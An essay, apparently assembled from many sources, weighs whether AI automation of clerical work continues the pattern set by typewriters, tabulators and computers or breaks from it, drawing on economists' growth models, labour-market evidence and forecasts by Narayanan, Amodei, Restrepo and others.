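# Is AI automation continuous with a century of clerical technology, or a break from it?

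## Clerical machines and three meanings of continuity

Clerical work is paid work that records, copies, calculates, files, transmits or retrieves information for an organisation. Until the late nineteenth century, clerks did it by hand, with pens, ledgers and pigeonholes. Since the 1870s, offices have bought a series of machines to do part of it, from the typewriter to the personal computer. Since the early 2020s, they have also bought AI systems that draft letters, summarise files and answer customers. Some economists see AI as the next in that series. Other economists and many AI researchers think it is a break, because it may in time do the parts of office work that every earlier machine left to people.

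### Clerical work and its tasks

The international classification of occupations, which WHO reproduces in its data standards, has a group for clerical support workers, who "record, organise, store, compute and retrieve information". Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, gives typists, bank tellers, receptionists and telephone switchboard operators as examples. National statistics define clerical work differently, and their definitions change over time. Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay by the economist David Deming, traces how the US census changed its labels. Before 1910 the census put all office workers under "clerks and copyists". It then had a heading for "stenographers and typists", and the word "secretary" did not appear until 1940. Figures for clerical employment are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which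 definition they use.

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as typing a letter or connecting a call, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that how finely to divide a job into tasks is a matter of choice. Typing a letter can count as one task or as four: striking the keys, correcting the errors, making the copy and addressing the envelope. The choice affects any estimate of the share of tasks automated (written β), which is the fraction of all tasks in an economy or industry that machines do. Two people who list an office's tasks differently will get different shares for the same office.

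### The machines

The table gives the year in which each machine first came into commercial or large-scale use. Most offices got it years or decades later.

| Machine | Year | Task it took over | Task it left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial typewriter | 1873 | Forming each letter on the page | Choosing the words, striking the keys |
| Punched-card tabulator | 1890 | Counting and totalling records | Punching the cards, deciding what to count |
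| Automatic telephone switching | 1892 | Connecting a local call | Long-distance calls, enquiries |
| Mainframe computer | 1951 | Payroll, billing and other bulk calculation | Preparing the data, writing the programs, settling exceptions |
| Word processor | 1964 | Retyping a page after a correction | Composing the text, typing it the first time |
| Personal computer | 1977 | Filing, copying and finding documents, once they were digital | Deciding what to write, keep and act on |
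| Spreadsheet | 1979 | Recalculating a table when one figure changes | Choosing the formulas and assumptions |

The US Census Bureau used Herman Hollerith's tabulator for the 1890 count. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana. Later clerical machines include the UNIVAC mainframe from the office-equipment maker Remington Rand, IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter for word processing, and the VisiCalc spreadsheet.

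The typewriter's early years illustrate diffusion, economists' term for the spread of a technology through firms and workers after its invention. According to American Business History Center (2021), Christopher Sholes and two partners patented their machine in 1868, and the Remington factory began shipping it in 1873. It cost $100, a large sum at the time. Its makers intended it for editors, authors and ministers, and businesses were slow to adopt it, perhaps because a typed letter seemed cold. Remington gave up on the product and sold it off in 1886. No single firm made typewriters by the million until after 1895, when a rival, Underwood, introduced a model that let typists see the line they were typing.

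### Automation, augmentation, reinstatement, takeoff

Automation means that a machine takes over a task that a person did. The telephone exchange is a clear example, because the caller dials and no operator plugs in a cord. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person better at a task the person still does. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro Worker* (2026) gives an example from an editor's office. The blogger used to walk to the library stacks to check a cited article. Now he looks articles up from his desk and checks many more of them.

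Many machines both automate and augment work, depending on how the tasks are divided. A word processor automates retyping and augments writing. Acemoglu and his co-authors count it as automation, but they distinguish automation that saves workers time from automation that makes their skills less valuable. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them hours, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which could make storytelling, the skill studios pay them for, cheap and common.

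Reinstatement, a term from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), is the creation of new tasks or jobs for people after automation has removed old ones. Data science is an office example. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, US statisticians gave it its own category in 2018, and by 2024, according to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 246,000 Americans held the job. Not every economist models reinstatement. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much of past growth came from automation, and they keep the list of tasks fixed. They treat typing figures into a spreadsheet as a new way to do a task that offices always had. This simplifies the mathematics, but their model cannot show people moving into new tasks.

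Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive tasks to automating nearly all of them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. In an insurance office, AI might be able to sort claims and write routine letters at the start, and also settle disputed claims and negotiate with brokers by the end. Davidson's measure depends on what AI could do, whether or not any insurer has bought it, so a long takeoff is different from slow diffusion.

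Other writers use the word differently. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures the time from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate as 1.5 years at full speed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any change in the history of the office.

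### Weak links

Suppose a manager spends thirty minutes deciding what a letter says and ten minutes typing it. She finishes three letters in two hours. With a machine that types instantly, she would finish four, and no further improvement in typing would get her to five. If she already had a typist who kept up with her, the machine would save the typist's wage but add no letters.

Economists call such tasks weak links. Output requires them, so the ones that improve most slowly hold back the whole. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with a car in which some parts could stand 300 miles an hour, but the parts that could not limit its speed.

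How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Roughly, if typing becomes 10% cheaper relative to deciding, a firm will use σ times 10% more typing for each unit of deciding. At σ = 0, the tasks are used in fixed proportions, such as one decision for each typed letter. When σ is below 1, tasks are weak links. When σ is 1 or above, enough typing could make up for almost any shortage of decisions, which makes no sense for letters and probably doesn't for most office work.

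When σ is below 1, firms buy more of a task as it gets cheaper, but not enough more to offset the lower price, so its share of total spending falls. Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in computers. Payments to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% of US business income to 4.3% in the late 1990s and have since dropped to 3.0%, though offices now have vastly more computing power. For their main calculations, they set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which they argue gives an upper limit for tasks. The figure is therefore a reasoned assumption about tasks rather than a direct measurement.

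The estimated gain from automation depends heavily on this assumption. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If machines did all of that work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, then by Jones and Tonetti's formula output would rise by 0.7% if σ is 0.25, by 2% if it is 0.5, by 6% if it is 0.75, and without limit if it is 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a scientific example similar to the manager and her letter. A computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert.

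### Three questions in one

Calling AI "continuous" with earlier clerical technology could mean that machines are taking over tasks at the same rate as before, that they are taking over the same kind of task, or that the effects on jobs and growth are the same. People who disagree about continuity are often answering different questions, and each question needs its own evidence.

One meaning of continuity concerns the automation rate (written x), which is the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year. If people do 60 of an office's 100 tasks and machines take over three of those 60 in a year, the rate for that year is 5%. Judging whether today's rate is normal requires a measured past rate and a present rate calculated in the same way.

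*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years earlier the progress arrived than the old trend predicted. If machines had been taking over one office task in a hundred each year and then took over fifteen in a single year, that progress would have arrived fourteen years early. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and a longer one a large discontinuity. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 technological trends it examined. But it had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so that proportion is an upper bound for technology in general.

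A trend can also speed up without a jump. After the printing press, by the group's figures, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. A smooth trend can be steep too. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski.

People first cite how fast firms and workers adopt AI, but this only partly answers the question about rate, because an office can buy a machine and automate very little with it. The comparison also depends on the starting dates. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates personal computers from the first mass-market models of 1977 and generative AI from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Dating generative AI from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead gives a much steeper adoption curve.

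The table's last column covers the kind of task. Older computers followed rules that programmers wrote in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that this suited them to routine work, which follows the same steps in the same order in a stable setting. AI learns from examples and can handle material that nobody has organised first, so it can be used for work that calls for judgement. In finance, according to *From Clerks to Agentic-AI* (2026), the computers of the 1980s and 1990s mainly expanded calculation and connections between firms, while AI is moving into monitoring, summarising, drafting and triage. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of whether AI can complete paid freelance projects, adds that human calculators replaced by electronic ones could learn another task, but an AI with general skills might learn the new job too.

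The last column has always been shrinking. The typewriter left corrections to the typist, and the word processor then took over most of that work. An AI that drafts a routine letter does something no earlier office machine did, but it also takes over a task the previous machine left to people, as each new machine has done. Stronger evidence of a break would be that little remains in the column and that people do not get the new tasks that appear. Tests on whole pieces of paid work measure this more directly than tests on single skills, since a job can survive the loss of several tasks.

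Employment and growth records measure effects. They show how many people work in each occupation, what happened to those whose tasks disappeared, how many new occupations appeared, and how fast income grew. Growth has been unusually steady. Jones notes that US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, computers and the internet. The pattern for jobs has been less steady. Acemoglu and his co-authors quote an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Yet Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the three decades before 2019, automation displaced workers faster, and new tasks created less work for people, than in the preceding decades. The claim that AI will have the same effects as past technology is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a period.

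The three answers need not agree. Jones and Tonetti run one scenario in which AI is "a continuation of historical patterns" and another in which it is "a break with the past". In both, AI is a machine that takes over tasks. The main difference is pace, since in the break scenario the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Speed alone may be enough to change the effects as well. A 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Conversely, AI could do work that no office machine has done, yet spread as slowly as the typewriter and leave growth at 2%.

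## The case that AI continues the old trend

The best-known case for continuity rests on how slowly people put new technology to use. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, a usage that has misled some readers, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, over decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that could escape human control or remake the world in a few years. They present their account as the median outcome but don't assign it a probability.

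### From the laboratory to the office

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread, and split the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. People and firms begin to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits slowly change so that people can make full use of them.

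In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that different things slow each stage of AI's development and adoption. Research slows when researchers concentrate on the same few ideas. Products lag behind methods because a model that usually gets a task right may still be too unreliable to sell, and because tests can measure the wrong thing. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Users then have to learn what a product is good for and where it is unsafe. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that whole industries adapt last and that this stage takes the most time.

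His standard example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories ran on one large central engine, and early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. An office that uses a chatbot to draft the same letters for the same approvals is at roughly the same stage as those early electric factories.

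Slow adoption also holds back invention. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers need feedback from real use to make the next advance. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. Narayanan thinks language models have learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account with *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

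In September 2025 the pair extended the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that earlier machines had already sped up much of the office work that AI now handles, so that work seldom delays the whole process. The remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. An insurance clerk stopped waiting for retyped letters decades ago, but may still wait for a doctor's report or a legal deadline. The argument weakens as AI moves from drafting letters to settling disputed claims, though even very capable software can't change a legal deadline.

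Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI's spread feels sudden. In the 1990s, a household heard about the internet, waited for PC prices to fall, practised at work or at a friend's house, and bought a dial-up connection years later. A new AI ability reaches users almost as soon as a company builds it, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. They think people mostly decide not to, and that instant availability has probably sped up adoption only slightly.

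### 150 years at 2%

US income per person has grown at a steady 2% a year for 150 years, which compounds to nearly a twentyfold rise. Every machine from the typewriter to the spreadsheet arrived in that time, and the rate did not pick up. Jones describes a "business as usual" future in which AI is the latest in a line of great inventions, takes decades to change the economy, as electricity and computers did, and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The IMF (2025), in its magazine, adds that railways, steam power and computing raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as today's.

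Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his published article, equates business as usual with Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology and puts it at one end of a range. He expects the truth to lie somewhere inside that range, and thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Anthropic, an AI company, approached him after he had finished the article, and he has been its paid employee, on leave from Stanford, since the end of June 2026.

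Jones suggests another possible reason growth has held steady at 2%: the great inventions may have kept it from slowing. If good ideas get harder to find, maintaining that rate takes an invention as important as electricity or the semiconductor every few decades, and AI of similar importance would maintain it a while longer. He calls this the pessimistic view, but it would also mean that AI much more important than electricity could raise growth.

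Or perhaps no past invention was general enough to raise the growth rate. Each automated some tasks and left the rest to people, and those remaining tasks limited how fast the economy could grow. If so, the record is a poor guide to a machine that automates nearly all work. Under either explanation, 150 years of steady growth support a forecast of 2% only if AI is comparable in scope to electricity or the computer, which is what the two sides disagree about.

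The economist Paul Krugman doubts any tight link between big inventions and fast growth, because radical new technology did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War, and the boom that computers did drive, in the 1990s and 2000s, faded disappointingly early. The postwar boom could still be a delayed effect of older inventions, which would fit the long lags Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but this is hard to tell from the growth figures alone.

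How much weight people give a steady trend seems to depend on what they already believed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median expert 25%. After the groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' didn't change. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), whose writer is sceptical of explosive growth, attributes this to weak arguments on both sides. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to pick analogies with reassuring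 endings. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the trend will break.

### The typing pool

Steady growth would be little comfort to clerks if the gains went to other people. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, addresses the worry about jobs in Chicago Booth's *History Offers a Reassuring Message on Automation*. Offices of the 1950s and 1960s had typing pools the size of basketball courts, staffed almost entirely by women, many of whom were retyping documents to make copies. Then came the copier, the fax machine, the word processor and the PC. A forecaster in about 1970 would have been gloomy, knowing that women wanted to join the workforce and that machines were about to eliminate their office jobs.

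The number of women in the US labour force rose from 20 million to 75 million, and the share of women who were in the labour force rose from under 35% to 60%. Their wages rose relative to men's as they moved into more productive work than retyping memos. Cochrane concludes that nobody can forecast employment by listing the current jobs that machines threaten.

But his starting figures fit 1950 better than 1970. By 1970 about 43% of American women were already in the labour force, so roughly a third of the rise came before word processors were common. He concedes that people with some specific skills, such as shorthand, did worse than others, and he finds the fall in men's participation, from 87.5% to 70%, worrying. National totals also can't show whether the typists got the better jobs or whether younger women did. The example is good evidence that an economy can lose a large category of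 office work and still employ more people, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that might learn the replacement jobs as well.

### What continuity predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to make predictions that would test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they give few dates or thresholds. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Still, their argument, combined with Jones's scenario and Cochrane's history, implies four testable predictions.

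| If AI continues the old trend | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Firms take decades to reorganise around AI | Firms in most industries hand whole processes to AI within a few years of its being able to do them |
| Tasks change inside jobs before jobs vanish | Large occupations collapse within a few years, with no period in which the work changed first |
| New work replaces displaced work | Employment falls for years outside a recession, and few new occupations appear |
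| Growth does not jump | Income per person in a rich country grows well above 3% a year for a decade |

The growth threshold needs some slack, because normal technologies can raise growth for a while. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), notes that broadband lifted US growth by roughly a percentage point in the late 1990s, to around 5%. That figure is for total output, which grows faster than output per person when the population is rising. She compares this with Anthropic's scenarios for AI, in which output grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. Growth of 2.4% would fit the continuity view, while growth of 15.4%, which Anthropic pairs with 12% unemployment, would contradict it. Growth of 5.4% would be a break if it lasted a decade, but a year or two at that rate would prove little.

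Radiology is the favourite example of tasks changing inside a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. Jones attributes this to weak links. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, but drivers would lose out if machines took over all their tasks. Narayanan goes further, observing that nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists still beat AI and suggesting that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, jobs could survive even when machines can do every task in them, and estimates of the share of tasks automated would be a poor guide to employment.

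Narayanan expects most future tasks to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He compares this change to the industrial revolution, which redefined nearly all work, and to the internet. Most knowledge work now runs through the internet, which would have sounded crazy when the internet was new. Some professions shrank drastically, but for most jobs the internet became another tool. The shift took a few decades and had only a small effect on productivity.

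Of the four predictions, gradual diffusion is the least useful for settling the dispute. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of the essay, objects that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technology. Someone who expects a break in the 2030s could accept slow adoption in 2026 without changing their view. The predictions about employment and growth distinguish the two views better, but they take the longest to test.

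The predictions from Narayanan and Kapoor that can be tested soonest are about AI's abilities. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A contest could settle either question without waiting to see how AI affects the economy. If AI won, that would weaken their claim that human limits matter in few real-world tasks, but not their argument about how slowly organisations change.

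### The reply to the models of 2026

People who hold this view no longer rely on doubts about AI's abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they themselves never did. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in their essay surged, which they called strange. They had predicted slow effects even if abilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. This is consistent, but it means that news from the laboratories can hardly ever count against them, and that only evidence about how AI is used can.

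They make one exception, for recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and it has become more prominent in their argument. In September 2025 they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in the organisations and laws around it. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, perhaps through self-improvement. He acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and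 that jobs would change radically instead.

He was still making the case in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). In November, Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, 2026).

Economists have a separate reply, which starts by granting the technologists' premise. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. They argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would still require five things at once:

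- Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, rather than shifting their money to goods that need human contact or scarce materials.
- Firms would have to invest, and someone would have to buy the output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to spare the economy serious damage.
- AI would have to automate research and so make technology itself grow explosively.

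Moll and Imas doubt that all five will hold. They suspect that people inside AI companies see their own work changing fast and assume the rest of the economy will follow.

They have bet publicly that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet does not show whether AI continues the old trend, since they would win even if growth reached 14%. Their own baseline also departs from business as usual. They think growth of 4–5% a year is reasonable and would already be massive. Over fifteen years, growth of 2% a year would make Americans about a third richer, while 4.7% would make them twice as rich.

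## The case that AI is a break

The case for a break is mostly about how much work AI will leave for people, whereas Moll and Imas dispute how fast the economy will grow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He has a commercial interest in how powerful people think AI is, but some economists without such an interest share part of his view. The argument has four parts that can be true or false separately.

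### The operator's part

Typing jobs multiplied as offices bought typewriters because, as Deming explains in *Forked Lightning*, a typewriter can't write by itself. Later office machines also needed people to punch the cards, prepare the data or type the first draft. Amodei's argument starts from this pattern. In Tawil's summary (*The AI Labor Debate*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026), earlier technologies left people clear roles, such as loading materials or running the machine that had replaced their muscles. AI can also do much of the operator's work, such as reading an incoming letter, deciding what it calls for and writing the answer.

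The journalist Rowland Manthorpe, in *The case of the disappearing secretary*, describes the traditional secretary as an interface. A manager spoke to her, and she dealt with the shorthand pad, the typewriter and the filing cabinet. The personal computer split her job among everyone, so managers now type their own letters and book their own flights. Manthorpe thinks AI may bring those tasks back together in software.

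One objection is that AI needs an operator too. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reports that no occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, the company's AI. He also finds that people who know their field get better results from Claude and recover better from its mistakes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why...* Checking is a large part of the operator's work, since one invented case can get a legal brief thrown out of court. Tawil points out that even if a model is right 99% of the time, a person may still have to check all of its output, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

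But needing one operator per machine is very different from needing one for many machines. Tawil gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout kiosks and one employee who watches them. The kiosks still need a person, but three people have lost their jobs. How many AI systems one clerk could watch depends on how much work the systems can finish unaided, and tests from the spring of 2026 gave very different answers. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks that take people an average of seven hours, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83% of cases. On the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects can take several days, the best system in March met the human standard on only 4.17% of them. These results date quickly, as McCrory estimates that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months.

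### Where displaced clerks would go

When automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, later generations of young women found other work, much of it typing. Amodei thinks AI may prevent this kind of move. According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei reasons that AI reaches neighbouring professions at the same time, and that the new jobs that would normally appear are cognitive work that AI is also well placed to do. A claims clerk who loses her job to AI could apply to be a billing clerk or a paralegal, but AI may be doing that work too. Reinstatement would then fail even if new tasks kept appearing, because machines would do them.

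Computers were general-purpose machines too. A mainframe could run the payroll of an insurer or a steelworks. Deming's figures show that the personal computer shrank every main category of clerical work at once after 1980. But managerial, professional and technical jobs grew as fast as clerical work declined. The fear of mass unemployment isn't new either. Manthorpe found a 1986 US National Academies report that recorded widespread claims that employment might soon become "a rarity for everyone".

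People who expect a break can answer that the mainframe's generality created work, since each new use needed programmers and people to prepare the data. The jobs that grew after 1980 mostly involved making sense of information, which those computers could not do but AI increasingly can. The false alarms of the 1980s are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they are weak evidence about a machine with abilities that computers then lacked.

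Trade theory offers a subtler objection. Even if AI were better than people at everything, people could specialise in the work where its lead was smallest, as a poor country can trade profitably with a rich one. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why this would not preserve labour's share of income. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do all human work, given enough computing power. If AI did only some of the essential tasks, its output would grow with every new data centre while people's output stayed fixed. Since growth requires both, it would be profitable to move computing power into the people's tasks as well. The tasks left to people protect workers while machines can't do them, but they are also the most valuable ones to automate.

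Restrepo thinks some non-essential work, such as crafts, hospitality and customer support, might stay entirely human. But pay in every job would have a ceiling. A worker could earn at most the amount of computing power needed to replace her at her most demanding task, multiplied by the extra output that one more unit of computing power would produce. If replacing an hour of her work took 10 units and each extra unit added $3 of output, she could earn no more than $30 an hour, however rich the economy became. Once computers had nine times the capacity needed to replace all human labour, workers would receive at most a tenth of national income.

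That would not necessarily make workers poorer. Restrepo proves that total wages would end up at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise withdraw and produce as they did before. The proof fails if machines compete with people for scarce land or energy, and it does not establish when any of this would happen. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, citing a 2023 estimate, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the low end, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers, which would have to double about sixteen times to match them.

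ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, objects that full automation is only a theoretical boundary case and that automation has never eliminated jobs on balance. The historical claim covers only machines that left many tasks to people. But the point about full automation does limit Restrepo's model, which describes where an economy would end up if AI could do everything and offers no evidence that AI will be able to.

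### Copying instead of rebuilding

A company can improve an AI model once and give the new version to all its customers, whereas electrifying a factory meant buying motors and rearranging the floor, and every new typewriter needed a typist. Tawil places Amodei, Korinek and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a camp that expects employers to adopt AI quickly because it works around the clock and costs less than staff. Such AI is called a "drop-in remote worker", meaning software that joins an existing office much as a new employee working from home would. Amodei argues that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and that the speed itself could cause disruption.

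McCrory's experience with business customers points the other way. According to 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, he said at Harvard in September 2026 that a capable model achieves little without the right background information. Large firms keep that information behind internal barriers and have to reorganise it first, so they pay for experiments well before they see gains. Tawil also cites incompatible old programs, unsettled legal liability, and licensing rules in medicine, law and finance as obstacles. Manthorpe notes that even Anthropic and OpenAI still manage their own staff with Workday, an ordinary software package.

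One reply is that new firms can skip the reorganisation. A company that builds its business around AI has no old filing system to convert, and could take customers from companies that do. Another is that a good enough AI could do the converting. Both are plausible, but evidence for them comes mainly from software. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have automated almost all of their coding, but their code and tools were already digital, unlike the claims files at most insurance offices.

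Copying a program is also much cheaper than running the copies. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as software can do it, and wages can fall suddenly. If computing power is scarce, firms wait until automating a task justifies the computing power it uses, which gives workers time to move to other work. The speed of change would then depend partly on the supply of chips. The short takeoffs in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy are not evidence that offices will change quickly, because he counts a task as automatable once firms could adapt within a year if they made it a priority, and he ignores lags between developing AI and deploying it.

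### AI that builds the next AI

Typewriters did not help design better typewriters, but Amodei wrote that AI is already speeding up the work of building its successors, in a feedback loop "gathering steam month by month". In a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei suggested that the current generation might be only one or two years from building the next on its own. If that happens, past rates of automation would be a poor guide to future ones, because the rate would keep rising. In Davidson's model, AI's contribution to research and investment shortens takeoff from about twelve years to five. Narayanan agrees that self-improvement could be the exception to his view.

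However, engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and income growth stayed at 2%. Restrepo also finds that automating all of science need not cause an explosion in growth. In his model, each discovery makes the next one harder, so growth settles at a steady rate, g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grew by 10% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 15% a year.

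That would still double output every five years, so an economy can break with the past without an explosion. Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate. If AI sped up chipmaking too, that rate could rise, and McCrory concedes that standard economic models then allow something like a singularity, though he does not expect one soon. Much therefore depends on whether factories and power stations can expand as fast as AI produces ideas.

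### Deming's position between the two

Deming (2024) expects AI to end office support jobs, such as administrative assistants and financial clerks, though he thinks it may take half a century. He argues that these jobs exist because storing and passing on information used to be expensive, and that AI will push the cost of routine information work towards zero. He compares them to farm jobs, most of which disappeared after steam and electricity replaced muscle, because people need only so much food. For clerks, this would be a break from the past, but it would happen at roughly the pace of earlier technological change.

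Deming is less sure about jobs that involve analysing information and helping to make decisions. AI does best where its training data contains many examples, while people can guess well from very little, so a person who knows when to overrule AI might do better than either alone. Business decisions are also often strategic. If two rival chains ask the same AI where to open new shops, the right answer for each depends on what the other will do, and he expects the company with the better person in charge to win.

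The first reason would disappear if AI learned to reason as well from few examples, and Deming says he was extrapolating from what he saw in 2024. The second depends on both companies having equally good AI. McCrory told his Harvard audience that stronger models consistently got better terms when negotiating with weaker ones, and that people did not notice the imbalance. If one company has a stronger model than its rival, that advantage may matter more than having a better manager.

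### Forecasts and what would refute them

Amodei made the clearest forecast. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He also wrote in an essay that if progress continued at its exponential pace, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

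Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. McCrory found that it had risen no faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, although hiring of young people in them had slowed, and he does not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. This counts against the early part of Amodei's range, but nearly four years of it remain. Amodei has also changed his emphasis. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's time, which is close to what Jones says about radiologists. In June, according to Lichtenberg, he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". If his view fits both outcomes, neither can test it, so the figures he gave in 2025 are the ones to check.

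Restrepo predicts that labour's share of income will shrink towards zero. Low unemployment would not refute him, since in his model people can keep working while their pay falls behind output. Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 allow an earlier test. With faster automation, knowledge workers get flat wages or lose their jobs, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026). In McCrory's extreme case, labour's share falls by about 15 percentage points from its current level, which he puts at 60%.

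If that share is still near 60% in 2030 and clerks' wages have kept up with output, the prediction of a fast break will have been wrong. A slower break would still be possible if AI can't yet handle most office work unaided, and people who expect a break could say they had only the date wrong. But if AI can handle that work, and displaced clerks have moved into new office jobs and kept them, the break argument's central claim about reinstatement would be wrong.

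## What typewriters, tabulating machines, word processors and spreadsheets did to office jobs

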